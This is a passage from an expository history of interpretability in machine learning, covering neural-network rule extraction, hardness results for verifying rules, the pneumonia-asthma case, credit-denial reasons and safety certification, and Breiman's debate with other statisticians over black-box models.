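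Testing on inputs and outputs cannot show whether the rules work in the same way as the network. The two small networks that computed the same function with different hidden units would have perfect fidelity as explanations of each other. This difference matters to an engineer who wants to repair the network and needs to know what its parts do, but not to a doctor who only needs to predict which patients the network will send home.

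Alexander and Mozer, at the University of Colorado, developed a method that compares rules with a network's weights. Each type of rule has a template, a pattern that a unit's weights would follow if the unit computed that rule. For example, a unit with three on/off inputs that fires when at least two are on could have three equal weights w and a constant of −1.5w. The method finds the value of w that brings the template closest to the unit's actual weights. Weights of 4.1, 3.8 and 4.0 with a constant of −6.1 would fit well with w at about 4, but weights of 9, 1 and 1 would fit badly. The method checks a rule against more than the unit's answers, but it gives a rule for one unit at a time, so it doesn't explain what the hidden units mean.

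### Checking a rule against every case

If a network has 20 on/off inputs, a program can check a rule against all of the roughly one million combinations, so there is no need to test samples. With 60 on/off inputs there are more than a billion billion combinations, and inputs that vary continuously can't be listed completely. To cover every possible input in those cases, a program has to analyze the network instead of running it.

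Wurm proved that checking whether a rule holds for every input to a network is hard in general. The proof concerns networks whose units output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, a common design in modern networks. For these networks, the problem is co-NP-complete. Roughly, this means that someone who finds an input that breaks the rule can quickly convince others, but nobody knows a method that quickly confirms every true rule. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

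The proof turns an old and famously hard puzzle into a question about a network. The puzzle gives a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether any choice of true and false for the letters satisfies all of them. Wurm builds a matching network in these steps:

1. Each letter gets one input between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, one for "true" and one for "false". At least one of the two is always zero.
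2. Each condition gets a hidden unit that adds up the units for its three parts and caps the total at 1. It stays at zero if none of its parts holds.
3. If there are q conditions, the output unit adds up their q units and subtracts q − 1. The output reaches 1 only if every condition's unit is at 1.

The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is true of the network exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Anyone with a fast way to check rules could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no one has managed in decades of research. Wurm also shows that checking remains hard for M-of-N rules and for rules such as "if the dose goes up, the predicted risk never goes down".

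Thrun had tried to verify extracted rules in 1995 with validity-interval analysis, though Wurm did not know of the attempt. Thrun's method could fail to confirm a true rule. Wurm's result suggests that any method that is always fast will probably fail to confirm some true rules. But the result applies to the worst case, and the rules for a particular network may be easy to check.

Finding good rules is hard as well as checking them. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, called for a consistent theoretical basis for a field that had until recently been "a disparate collection of empirical results". One of the co-authors, Mostefa Golea, had supplied part of it in a 1996 workshop paper. According to Diederich, Golea proved the following:

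- Finding the smallest set of ordinary if-then rules that expresses what a trained network computes is hard in the worst case.
- An extraction algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in 1994, before TREPAN, does not always finish in polynomial time. In other words, its running time can grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem.
- The hardness result does not apply to networks without hidden units, but finding the best M-of-N rule for such a network is again hard.

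"Hard" here means NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as a large class of problems, including the puzzle above, that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Later writers sometimes overstated the result. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, for example, states without qualification that producing rules from multilayer networks is NP-hard. Guaranteeing the smallest exact set is difficult, but producing some rules is easy, and TREPAN did so routinely.

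Golea's result also doesn't show that networks are worse than other sources of rules, since extracting rules directly from the data is NP-hard in many cases too, according to Zhou's summary of the paper. The result concerns how hard it is to find a short set of rules, not whether one exists. A network may have a short and exact description that no practical method finds, or it may have none, as Thrun suspected of many networks.

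### Do fewer rules make an explanation easier to understand?

Researchers in the 1990s had a more demanding idea of comprehensibility than their measurements suggest. Craven's thesis quotes Ryszard Michalski's 1983 principle that descriptions should be "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce". But counting rules and conditions was much easier than measuring similarity to an expert's account.

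The count depends heavily on how someone writes the rules. Diederich points out that one can rewrite a few rules with many conditions as many rules with few conditions. A single M-of-N rule can stand for hundreds of ordinary ones. Counting tests instead of conditions can also change which of two trees looks simpler, as it did with TREPAN and C4.5.

A count also ignores the content of the conditions. One of the support vector machines in Diederich's experiment learned to recognise articles by a particular author. The extracted rule set seems admirably short, with seven rules and 17 conditions that use only nine of 200 possible words. One rule attributes an article to this author if the frequency of "market" is at or below one threshold and the frequency of "number" is above another. Anyone can follow that rule, but it's hard to say what it teaches a reader about the author.

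The rules from a model that recognised an article's topic were worse. One rule assigned an article to "other topic" if eleven words, including "oil", "investor", "jordan" and "long", were all at or below given frequencies. Diederich considered this rule particularly problematic, and noted that people struggle to understand lists of unrelated words out of context. He also doubted that a few short rules are always the best explanation. Someone exploring how a model behaves may learn more from several different sets of rules, though others may want only the simplest set.

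These doubts called for tests on readers, but the extraction studies generally relied on counting rules. Barakat and Diederich, for example, judged their heart-disease rules comprehensible without asking any doctors to use them. The closest thing to a test came later, when Muggleton and colleagues ran experiments with logic programs, though these did not come from neural networks. In those experiments, a program's length seemed a poor guide to how well students understood it. Length matters at the extremes, since nobody can keep 10,000 rules in mind. But when explanations are short enough to read, counting the rules is a poor substitute for testing whether people can use them to predict what the network will do.

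## Why did doctors, lenders and safety engineers insist on explanations?

Most rule-extraction researchers did not say what a reader would do with the rules. Outside computer science, people who asked for explanations usually had a particular use in mind. A doctor had to decide whether to follow a program's advice, and an American lender had to tell applicants why it had rejected them. An engineer had to show that a control system was safe enough to install.

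### What physicians asked for in 1981

Before neural networks were common in medicine, physicians ranked explanation first among their demands of computer systems. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians about computer consultation systems, which advise on diagnosis and treatment. Shortliffe had helped to build MYCIN, the expert system that could answer "why". Of those surveyed, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in 1980. The other 61 had not registered. They were Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors, and made up 41 per cent of those the researchers approached.

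The physicians rated 15 statements about what such a system should be able to do. An average of +2 would mean that everyone strongly agreed, and −2 that everyone strongly disagreed. These are some of the results:

| The system should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
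| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Surgeons were less willing than other doctors to accept medical computing, and private practitioners expected it to do less good than academics did, but the groups did not differ noticeably in their demands. Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course. Their demands, averaged across all statements, had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, while the order of importance stayed the same.

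Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. The ratings do not quite show this. Both statements about accuracy described a program that was never wrong, and a doctor who accepts some errors may still care a great deal about how many there are. Nobody asked the physicians to choose between a program that was right 90 per cent of the time but gave no reasons and one that was right 80 per cent of the time and gave reasons. Most of the physicians had also never used the kind of program they were describing.

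One of the survey's recommendations was that a system should justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms, but a persuasive explanation may still describe the program inaccurately.

### Negligence, and whether networks were worth the trouble

Neural networks spread quickly through medical research in the 1990s. Dybowski (2000), in *Neural Computation in Medicine*, counted two articles on them in Medline for 1990 and 473 for 1998. Anna Hart and Jeremy Wyatt examined how to evaluate these black boxes as medical decision aids in a 1990 article that arose from their study of neural networks.

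Wyatt returned to the subject in *Prognostic models* (1995), where he and the statistician Douglas Altman asked why doctors ignored most of the hundreds of models researchers published every year to predict patients' outcomes. Part of their answer was that doctors did not find the models credible. Wyatt and Altman wanted a model's structure to be apparent and its predictions to make sense to the doctor, partly for a legal reason. They wrote that the law would only then treat the doctor as a "learned intermediary" in a negligence case, which is roughly a professional who stands between a product and a patient and applies independent judgement. A doctor who cannot tell why a network predicts that a patient will recover has little to judge except the prediction itself. Wyatt and Altman therefore considered neural networks less suitable for clinical use.

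The same year, Wyatt questioned in the *Lancet* whether neural networks offered enough to make up for being opaque. *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (Dybowski and Gant, 2001) quotes the argument. Advocates presented accuracy as the networks' main advantage, but StatLog, a large European project, had compared five kinds of network with 19 statistical and decision-tree methods on 22 data sets. A network was the most accurate on only one data set, which concerned DNA. Traditional statistical methods were the most accurate on 15, including all three medical data sets.

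This argument is decisive only if a hospital always has a readable model that is just as good. Counting first places exaggerates the networks' weakness, because a method can come a close second every time and win nothing. StatLog's own report, which Donald Michie co-edited, said that carefully used networks were the best or near best in nearly all cases. A hospital has to find out how much accuracy it would lose on its own problem by choosing a model its doctors can read.

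### The pneumonia study

Researchers on a pneumonia project faced this choice in the mid-1990s. They wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. This would save money and keep low-risk patients away from the dangers of a hospital.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. About 11 per cent had died. Each record contained 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The methods included logistic regression, a program that learned rules, and a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights.

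The researchers wanted to find patients who could safely stay at home, so they used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of them had died. They repeated this for groups ranging from 10 to 60 per cent of all patients. At every group size, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. When about 30 per cent of patients were selected, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those had died. The differences were so small that the researchers estimated they would need at least 27,000 cases, and usually far more, to show that any of the models differed from logistic regression.

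Cooper and colleagues called the network an effective black-box procedure, and added that it was difficult to inspect what it had learned or to modify it to include medical knowledge missing from the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported the discovery that made the project famous, which Cooper and colleagues had not reported. Caruana had worked on the original study.

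On one of the project's data sets, the rule-learning program had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where effective treatment brought their risk below average. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) also reports the project doctors' explanation that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and get help sooner.

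The pattern was dangerous because hospitals would use the predictions to decide whom to admit. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home but only 5 per cent die in intensive care. The records show only the 5 per cent death rate. A model trained on them ranks asthmatics among the safest patients, and a hospital that follows it sends them home, where 20 per cent would die.

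Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the mistake, because those patients received the same care. A model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would score better. Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption that makes this mistake possible, that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They made it because randomly sending seriously ill patients home to collect better data would be unethical.

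The team inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern too, since it was in the data, but nobody found it inside the network. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team also knew of ways to repair this fault, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then advise against admitting them. The team went ahead only with models they could understand, such as logistic regression. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but as a single number that the researchers could set to zero or change from negative to positive.

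It is hard to say how much accuracy the project lost by choosing logistic regression over the neural network. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one of the project's data sets, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a large difference. On the data set of 14,199 patients, the network was ahead by only about 0.02, and the 1997 comparison, which used a different measure, found no reliable difference.

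The readable rules were not a complete safeguard either. In the 1997 comparison, the rule-learning program's models contained an average of 204 rules, so a reader could easily have overlooked an odd one. The program had also missed similar patterns. Caruana and colleagues found these two decades later, when they trained a more flexible kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients. It calculates a risk score as

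risk score = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one finding, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured map for a pair of findings that interact. The model had 56 of these terms and scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Its graphs showed the asthma effect, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that early, aggressive care was again the cause. If the 1990s team had repaired the network for asthma alone and put it to use, the other two patterns would probably have remained.

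The graphs also revealed problems in the records. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database had coded all normal and missing heart rates as zero.

A reader still needs to know what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would want to keep the asthma pattern, because it correctly predicts who will survive under existing care, but the pattern is wrong for deciding whom to admit. Analyzing the network alone could not have settled whether to keep the pattern, because that depends on how people intend to use the prediction.

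The pneumonia study is good evidence that people can catch dangerous errors by reading a model, provided they have medical knowledge. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because the team never established what its own network had learned. Also, the account of why the team rejected that network comes from a participant writing some twenty years later.

### Would a clinical trial have been enough?

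Some researchers replied that doctors should judge a model by its results. Dybowski and Gant argued that people would generally approve a conventional statistical model if it had a reasonable basis, had proved accurate over a wide range of cases and was monitored in use. They saw no reason to treat neural networks differently, and thought interpretability mattered more when researchers wanted to learn something new from the data. *OASIS +* (2021), a paper on predicting deaths in hospital, proposes holding predictive models to the same standard as medicines, so that hospitals would adopt a model that improved patients' outcomes in a clinical trial. The computer scientist Regina Barzilay told Undark, in *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, that doctors do not have to understand how a system reaches a decision to use it, since medicine is full of technologies they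 do not really understand.

Critics of black boxes also wanted trials. Wyatt and Altman compared relying on a model's accuracy alone to prescribing a drug tested only in the laboratory. They called for controlled studies of what happens to patients when doctors receive the predictions. Cooper and colleagues suggested such a trial for pneumonia, in which randomly chosen clinicians would receive the predictions and others would not. The trial would compare how the two groups' patients fared and how many stayed at home.

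A trial measures the effect on patients directly, which no explanation can do. It would also have tested the assumption about home treatment that the hospital records could not. But asthmatics would have been harmed during the trial, and the overall result might have hidden that harm. Under the invented risks used earlier, if the model sends home 300 asthmatics who would otherwise have gone to intensive care, their deaths rise from 15 to 60. If the model also prevents 50 deaths among everyone else, the trial would show five fewer deaths overall.

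The researchers could discover this by analysing asthmatics separately, but only if they already suspected that asthma mattered. With a readable model, they can see where to look before any patient is at risk. This is a reason to examine a model before a trial, but the trial is still needed because doctors may read the model and miss its worst fault.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders already had a legal duty to give reasons for rejecting applicants when neural networks came into use. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the act to race and other characteristics, and required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they could request those reasons. Reasons make discrimination harder to hide and let applicants correct a mistake or improve their next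 application.

Regulation B, which puts the act into practice, does not let a lender say merely that the applicant's score was too low. The lender has to name the principal reasons. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that more than four are unlikely to help, and describes ways to choose them for a scoring system. One way is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed:

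| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Debt compared with income | 30 | 28 | none |

In this invented case, the lender would name late payments first and time in the job second. Ranking factors this way works well when a score is a sum of separate points, but a neural network does not calculate its score that way.

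Firms that sold neural networks to the financial industry in the 1990s had a partial answer. In 1992 the American company HNC Software applied for a patent on a system that used a neural network to detect fraudulent card transactions. The system could output "reason codes", which indicated how much different variables had contributed to a result. A lender could also use sensitivity analysis, changing one of an applicant's details to a more typical value to see how much the score changed.

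Changing one detail at a time can miss the reason for a decision altogether. Suppose a network rejects anyone who has either a recent default or very high debt, and an applicant has both. Removing either one leaves the other, so the network still rejects the applicant. The method would then make both seem irrelevant, though together they fully explain the rejection.

The commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a decision, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor, such as the age of their car, relates to creditworthiness. Lenders need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. This part of the law therefore requires something closer to one line of MYCIN's trace than to a justification.

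The duty makes no exception for complicated models. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. The bureau can change its guidance, but only Congress can abolish the duty to give specific reasons, because it is in the statute. The act does not settle how faithful a reason has to be to the model, a problem that rule-extraction researchers had already met when they measured fidelity.

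### Certifying a network for critical use

Safety engineers needed to know what a network would do in untested situations. In 1993 Gerald Peterson wrote that people would not use neural networks in critical applications unless convinced that the networks would perform reliably. As Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) recount in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, he thought this trust required understanding a network's "inner workings". Michie had made a similar demand of software for nuclear power stations.

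A manufacturer may be unable to sell a safety-critical system without a certificate. The aviation guideline DO-178B, published in 1992, shows why a neural network was difficult to certify. Developers who follow it trace software back to written requirements, so that every part has a stated purpose. For critical software, they also show that their tests have exercised the structure of the code, such as both outcomes of each decision.

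These checks reveal little about a trained network. Its program is mostly a short routine that applies the weights, and a single test case may run every line of it. The network's behavior depends on the weights, and nobody can trace any of NETtalk's 18,629 weights to a written requirement. Pomerleau's steering software could have executed every instruction correctly when it swerved at the bridge.

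Testing the network's behaviour instead takes an extremely long time when failures must be very rare. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a controller fails less than once in a million hours. If it failed exactly that often, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of running for three million hours without a failure. The engineer would need about three million hours of faultless operation, or 342 years with one machine, to be reasonably confident. The test conditions would also have to match those in use. Engineers therefore have a better argument for looking inside a network than doctors do, because deaths from pneumonia are common enough to count.

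Peterson's conclusion is still too strong if it means people must understand everything a network does. Thrun proved that certain positions of a robot arm were safe according to his network, though nobody had explained all its hidden units in readable terms. A proof about the dangerous cases may be more useful for certification than a general explanation. An engineer would still have to show that the network's predictions matched the real arm.

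### One word for several purposes

*Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets* (2024) gives several reasons why black-box models are a problem in medicine. Errors are hard to find and correct, a lack of accountability undermines trust, and doctors have an ethical duty to justify their decisions in terms people can understand. People often ask for "an explanation" to meet all of these needs, but an explanation that meets one need may be useless for another.

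To find a model's errors, people need an explanation that reproduces its mistakes and covers patients nobody has thought to test. Dybowski and Gant distinguish a summary of how each input affects the output, a set of rules for the whole model, and a step-by-step account of one case. An engineer or doctor looking for unknown faults would usually want the summary or the rules, since separate accounts of each patient might never reveal the asthma pattern.

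**Justifying a decision to the person affected** requires giving the reasons for that person's case, which must be both true of the model and good reasons. "You have asthma, so your risk is low" might accurately explain why a model advised sending a patient home, but it would be a bad justification. An applicant refused a loan because of the age of a car may also think the reason is a bad one. Europeans began to debate a legal right to an explanation after the European Union adopted new data-protection rules in 2016. Such a right is worth less if people can learn the model's reasons but have no way to challenge them.

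Assigning responsibility for an accident depends on records as much as on explanations. Investigators need to know what input the system received, what it recommended and what the people in charge could see. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. Engineers investigating the failure need a detailed account of the car's decisions, while the driver only needs to know in time that the car has not recognised the cyclist. A court may not need to understand the network if the law makes the manufacturer liable whatever the cause.

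**Winning trust** is the easiest purpose to achieve badly, because an explanation can make people more confident in an unreliable model. A better aim is for doctors to trust a program when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A hospital could test this by giving doctors correct and incorrect recommendations, with and without explanations. If the explanations led doctors to accept more recommendations of both kinds, they would have increased trust without improving the independent judgement that Wyatt and Altman expected of doctors.

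## Why did some researchers reject the criticism?

Other researchers thought the demand for readable models was a mistake. Leo Breiman, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case against it. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he argued that people should judge a model by how well it predicts cases left out of its training data. He also argued that people can often learn more about the world from an accurate model nobody can read than from a readable one that predicts badly.

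Breiman was writing for statisticians, and he divided them into two cultures. The larger one, which he put at 98 per cent of the profession, starts by assuming a formula for how nature produces the data, such as

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ + random noise

Statisticians in this culture estimate the b's from the data and then interpret them as facts about the world. Researchers in the smaller culture treat nature's workings as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts y well from the x's.

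Breiman objected that the first culture's conclusions describe the formula, and hold for nature only if the formula resembles it. He recalled a study that tested whether a university paid women less than men by fitting such a formula to staff salaries, using gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether salaries followed the formula. Standard tests were little help in checking this. When Breiman simulated data with seven variables, they did not reject a straight-line formula until the data departed from it to an extreme degree.

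### Where the preference for prediction came from

Breiman had formed these views during thirteen years as a consultant. One client, the US Environmental Protection Agency, wanted to use a quick laboratory measurement to tell whether a compound contained chlorine. He built a decision tree from a set of 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When he described trees to a prominent statistician at Berkeley, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

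*How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* (Jones, 2018) traces consulting work of this kind back to the decades after the Second World War. Much of it took place outside statistics departments, in company laboratories and engineering schools, with money from American military and intelligence agencies that wanted machines to find tanks and planes in reconnaissance photographs. Laveen Kanal, who had worked on the Army's tank-recognition project, wrote in 1968 that his field owed its successes to turning problems of perception into problems of classification. By then, according to Jones, most researchers in the field cared little whether a neural network resembled a brain, so long as it classified well.

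Similar ideas developed elsewhere. In 1962 the American mathematician John Tukey called for a science of data analysis that would seek "scope and usefulness rather than security". In Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues found that modeling how data arose did not work when there were many variables, so they looked directly for functions that predicted well. Vapnik called the older approach realist and his own instrumentalist, because his treats a model as a tool instead of a description. This research produced the support vector machine in the 1990s, when he worked at Bell Labs in the United States.

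*Decision Trees, Random Forests, and the Genealogy of the Black Box* (2023), a chapter by Jones, describes how decision trees went from being notably easy to read in the late 1980s to being parts of large, opaque combinations called ensembles a decade later. Ensembles predicted better than any single model. In 2009, one won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings.

Jones's history suggests that prediction won largely because sponsors and companies had huge amounts of data and questions whose answers they could check. That is a good reason to use an opaque model for those questions, but other questions may still require understanding. Jones also says that the revival of neural networks from about 2012 depended on ensembles having made opaque models acceptable. He gives limited evidence for this, and the networks' sudden success at recognising images was probably at least as important.

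### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's preferred ensemble was his own random forest, which combines many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the cases. At each branch, the program can use only a few variables, also chosen at random. The forest gives the answer that most of its trees reach. In a test on recognising letters of the alphabet, a single tree was wrong 12.4 per cent of the time and a forest 3.4 per cent. On diabetes data the forest barely helped, cutting the error rate from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent. Breiman gave single trees a B for prediction and an A+ for interpretability, which seems too high given Quinlan's chess tree. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

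Friends in medical statistics told Breiman that doctors would still choose logistic regression because they could interpret it. He answered that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", and that an opaque model could provide it. His main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables recorded for each patient.

He asked both methods which variables mattered. For logistic regression he did what most analysts do, and divided each coefficient by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it is. Variables 7 and 11 came out on top. For the forest, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among patients that a tree had not seen in training, and counted how many more mistakes the tree made. This picked out variables 12 and 17. He then tested the choices:

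| Prediction method | Patients classified wrongly |
|---|---|
| Assume that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 only | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 only | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression, variable 17 only | 19.3% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |
| Random forest, variable 12 only or variable 17 only | 14.3% |

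The variables that the regression had singled out, when used by themselves, produced more errors than assuming that everyone survived. Variables 12 and 17 were strongly correlated, and a forest that used both did no better than a forest that used either one alone. When Breiman applied the same shuffling test to the regression, neither variable 12 nor variable 17 was among its top three.

This is good evidence that a readable model can mislead its readers, but weaker evidence for preferring an opaque one. A regression on variable 12 alone is about as readable as a model can be, yet it predicted better than the regression on all 19 variables and made only about five more mistakes than the full forest among the 155 patients. The comparison somewhat overstates how well variable 12 predicts, because Breiman had picked it using the same patients. Still, it suggests that a hospital could use a forest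 to find the important variable and then use a readable model in practice. Breiman also identified the variables only by number, so a doctor reading the example could not judge whether the forest's choice made medical sense.

Breiman extracted information about hepatitis, but it did not explain why the forest expected a particular patient to die. Zhou later drew a similar distinction for rules extracted from neural networks. Breiman's answer could satisfy a medical researcher, but a doctor deciding whether to believe one prediction would still have to make sense of hundreds of voting trees.

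### Many models that fit equally well

Breiman had another argument against trusting readable models. Many different models often predict about equally well, but the variables that appear important differ from one model to the next. He named the argument after *Rashomon*, a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events.

Suppose a hospital has these records of 100 patients with liver disease. The figures are invented.

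| Jaundice | Swollen abdomen | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 18 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| No | No | 72 | 3 |

One analyst predicts death for every patient with jaundice and is wrong about nine patients. Another predicts death for every patient with a swollen abdomen and is also wrong about nine. A rule that predicts death only when a patient has both signs makes nine errors, and so does a rule that predicts it when a patient has either. Anyone can read all four rules, but all four fit the data equally well. For a patient with jaundice and a flat abdomen, two of the rules predict death and two predict survival.

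There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and Breiman said that many of the resulting formulas usually fit almost as well as the best one. He found that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training cases could produce quite a different decision tree with nearly the same error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, on data with only three inputs, and got 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate. He proposed combining many models, which makes the predictions more stable but sacrifices readability.

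The Rashomon problem is a serious objection to treating a readable model as a description of nature, but reading a model can still show how it produces its predictions. If the hospital adopts the jaundice rule, jaundice is the reason for its predictions, whatever causes the deaths. A lender that has to tell an applicant why it refused a loan needs to explain how its model produced the result.

The problem also affects what people learn from opaque models. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, pointed out in a reply to Breiman that a variable may be important in one black box and absent from another that is just as accurate. Breiman admitted that "importance" had no satisfactory theoretical definition. If a problem has many equally good models, some may also be readable, and Cynthia Rudin later made this possibility central to her case for interpretable models.

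### What other statisticians replied

David Cox, whose method for analysing survival times was one of the standard formulas Breiman complained about, accepted that a black box is sometimes better. His examples were short-term economic forecasts and flood warnings, where the future closely resembles the data. But people often want to know what would happen under quite different conditions, such as how many fewer cancers there would be if American doctors used 10 per cent fewer X-rays. Testing a model on held-out cases cannot answer this, because those cases were collected while doctors used X-rays at the usual rate, so researchers need to know how X-rays cause cancer.

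Breiman agreed with Cox that, for such questions, it was reasonable to combine whatever data existed with scientific knowledge in a simple model. They disagreed about everyday practice. Cox described a careful analyst who starts from a scientific question and uses formal tests as rough guides. Breiman replied that far more people run a standard statistics package, and that these people need tools that don't require Cox's skill.

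Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford, wrote that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes". He allowed that the post office needs only correct readings of handwritten addresses, but said that most studies look for causes. He also said that new methods tend to look better than old ones because researchers choose favourable examples and put less effort into tuning the old method. The hepatitis data Breiman used came from the thesis of Gail Gong, and Efron had analysed them with her. When they repeatedly resampled the patients, variable 12 or variable 17 appeared in 60 per cent of the models, but variable 19 appeared in 59 per cent, so it was less clear than Breiman implied that 12 and 17 were the ones that mattered.

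Breiman answered that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists do not go back to Newton to explain the cosmos just because general relativity is harder to understand. The comparison is uneven, though. Physicists can write general relativity in one line and work out what it implies for situations nobody has observed, but a random forest offers no such way to reason beyond its data.

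Hoadley challenged the assumption that accurate models must be opaque. Fair, Isaac's clients insisted on scoring formulas they could understand, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them. He had built a scorecard that added up points for 27 characteristics of a borrower, using 162 weights. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Breiman called the company an exception. He described an investment firm that picked shares with large neural networks. To explain the networks to clients, its staff fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed them the trees. The head of the group told Breiman that this kept the clients happy.

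Breiman told this story to show that interpretability is a secondary goal that a firm can get around. It also shows how rule extraction could go wrong in practice. The firm used much the same method as TREPAN, but Breiman mentions no check on whether the trees agreed with the networks.

### Forecasting crime without explaining it

Richard Berk, a statistician who chaired the criminology department at the University of Pennsylvania, applied the same approach to people on probation and parole. In *Algorithmic criminology*, Berk (2013) calls his method a black box "for which no apologies are made". He told Trey Popp, a journalist who profiled him in 2017, that he was trying to forecast crime, not explain it, and that he would use shoe size or sunspots if they predicted homicide.

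Philadelphia's probation department supervised about 50,000 people and wanted to find the few who were dangerous or in danger. One of Berk's random forests predicted who would commit or attempt a homicide, die in one, or survive a shooting. About 2 per cent of the people fell into one of these groups. The officials considered missing one of them 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so Berk built that ratio into the program. If p is a person's risk, flagging that person is the better choice when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21, about 5 per cent.

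On cases left out of each tree's training, the forest correctly classified 77 per cent of the people it was meant to identify and 91 per cent of the others. But the others were so numerous that it flagged 987 people wrongly and 153 correctly. Only about 13 per cent of its positive predictions were right, compared with 99.6 per cent of its negative ones.

Whether that is good enough depends on what officials do with the forecast. In 2007 the department took about 1,600 people whom Berk's method had rated low-risk and randomly assigned some of them to much lighter supervision. According to Popp, the two groups reoffended at about the same rate over the next year, although each officer in the lighter scheme handled 400 people instead of 150. This is a strong argument for using the black box to choose people for lighter supervision, because the department tested that decision. It would not justify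 locking people up because of a warning that is usually wrong.

Popp also reports a comparison on 30,000 other cases, which included 322 people charged with homicide or attempted homicide. A standard logistic regression flagged two people, one of them correctly. Berk's forest flagged more than 1,700, including 137 of the 322. Some of this difference probably comes from the threshold, since a standard regression flags only people whose estimated risk is above 50 per cent and would have flagged many more with a lower threshold.

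A study of another forecasting tool gives a reason to doubt that crime forecasts need complex models. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. According to the University of Chicago's business school, COMPAS was right for about 65 per cent of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and a model that used only age and the number of past convictions did slightly better.

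Berk defended his method by comparing it with judges. A judge also treats a defendant like similar people seen before, and nobody can inspect the judge's intuition. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human decisions are transparent. But a judge can usually be asked for reasons in court, and even if those reasons don't fully explain the decision, a higher court can reject them.

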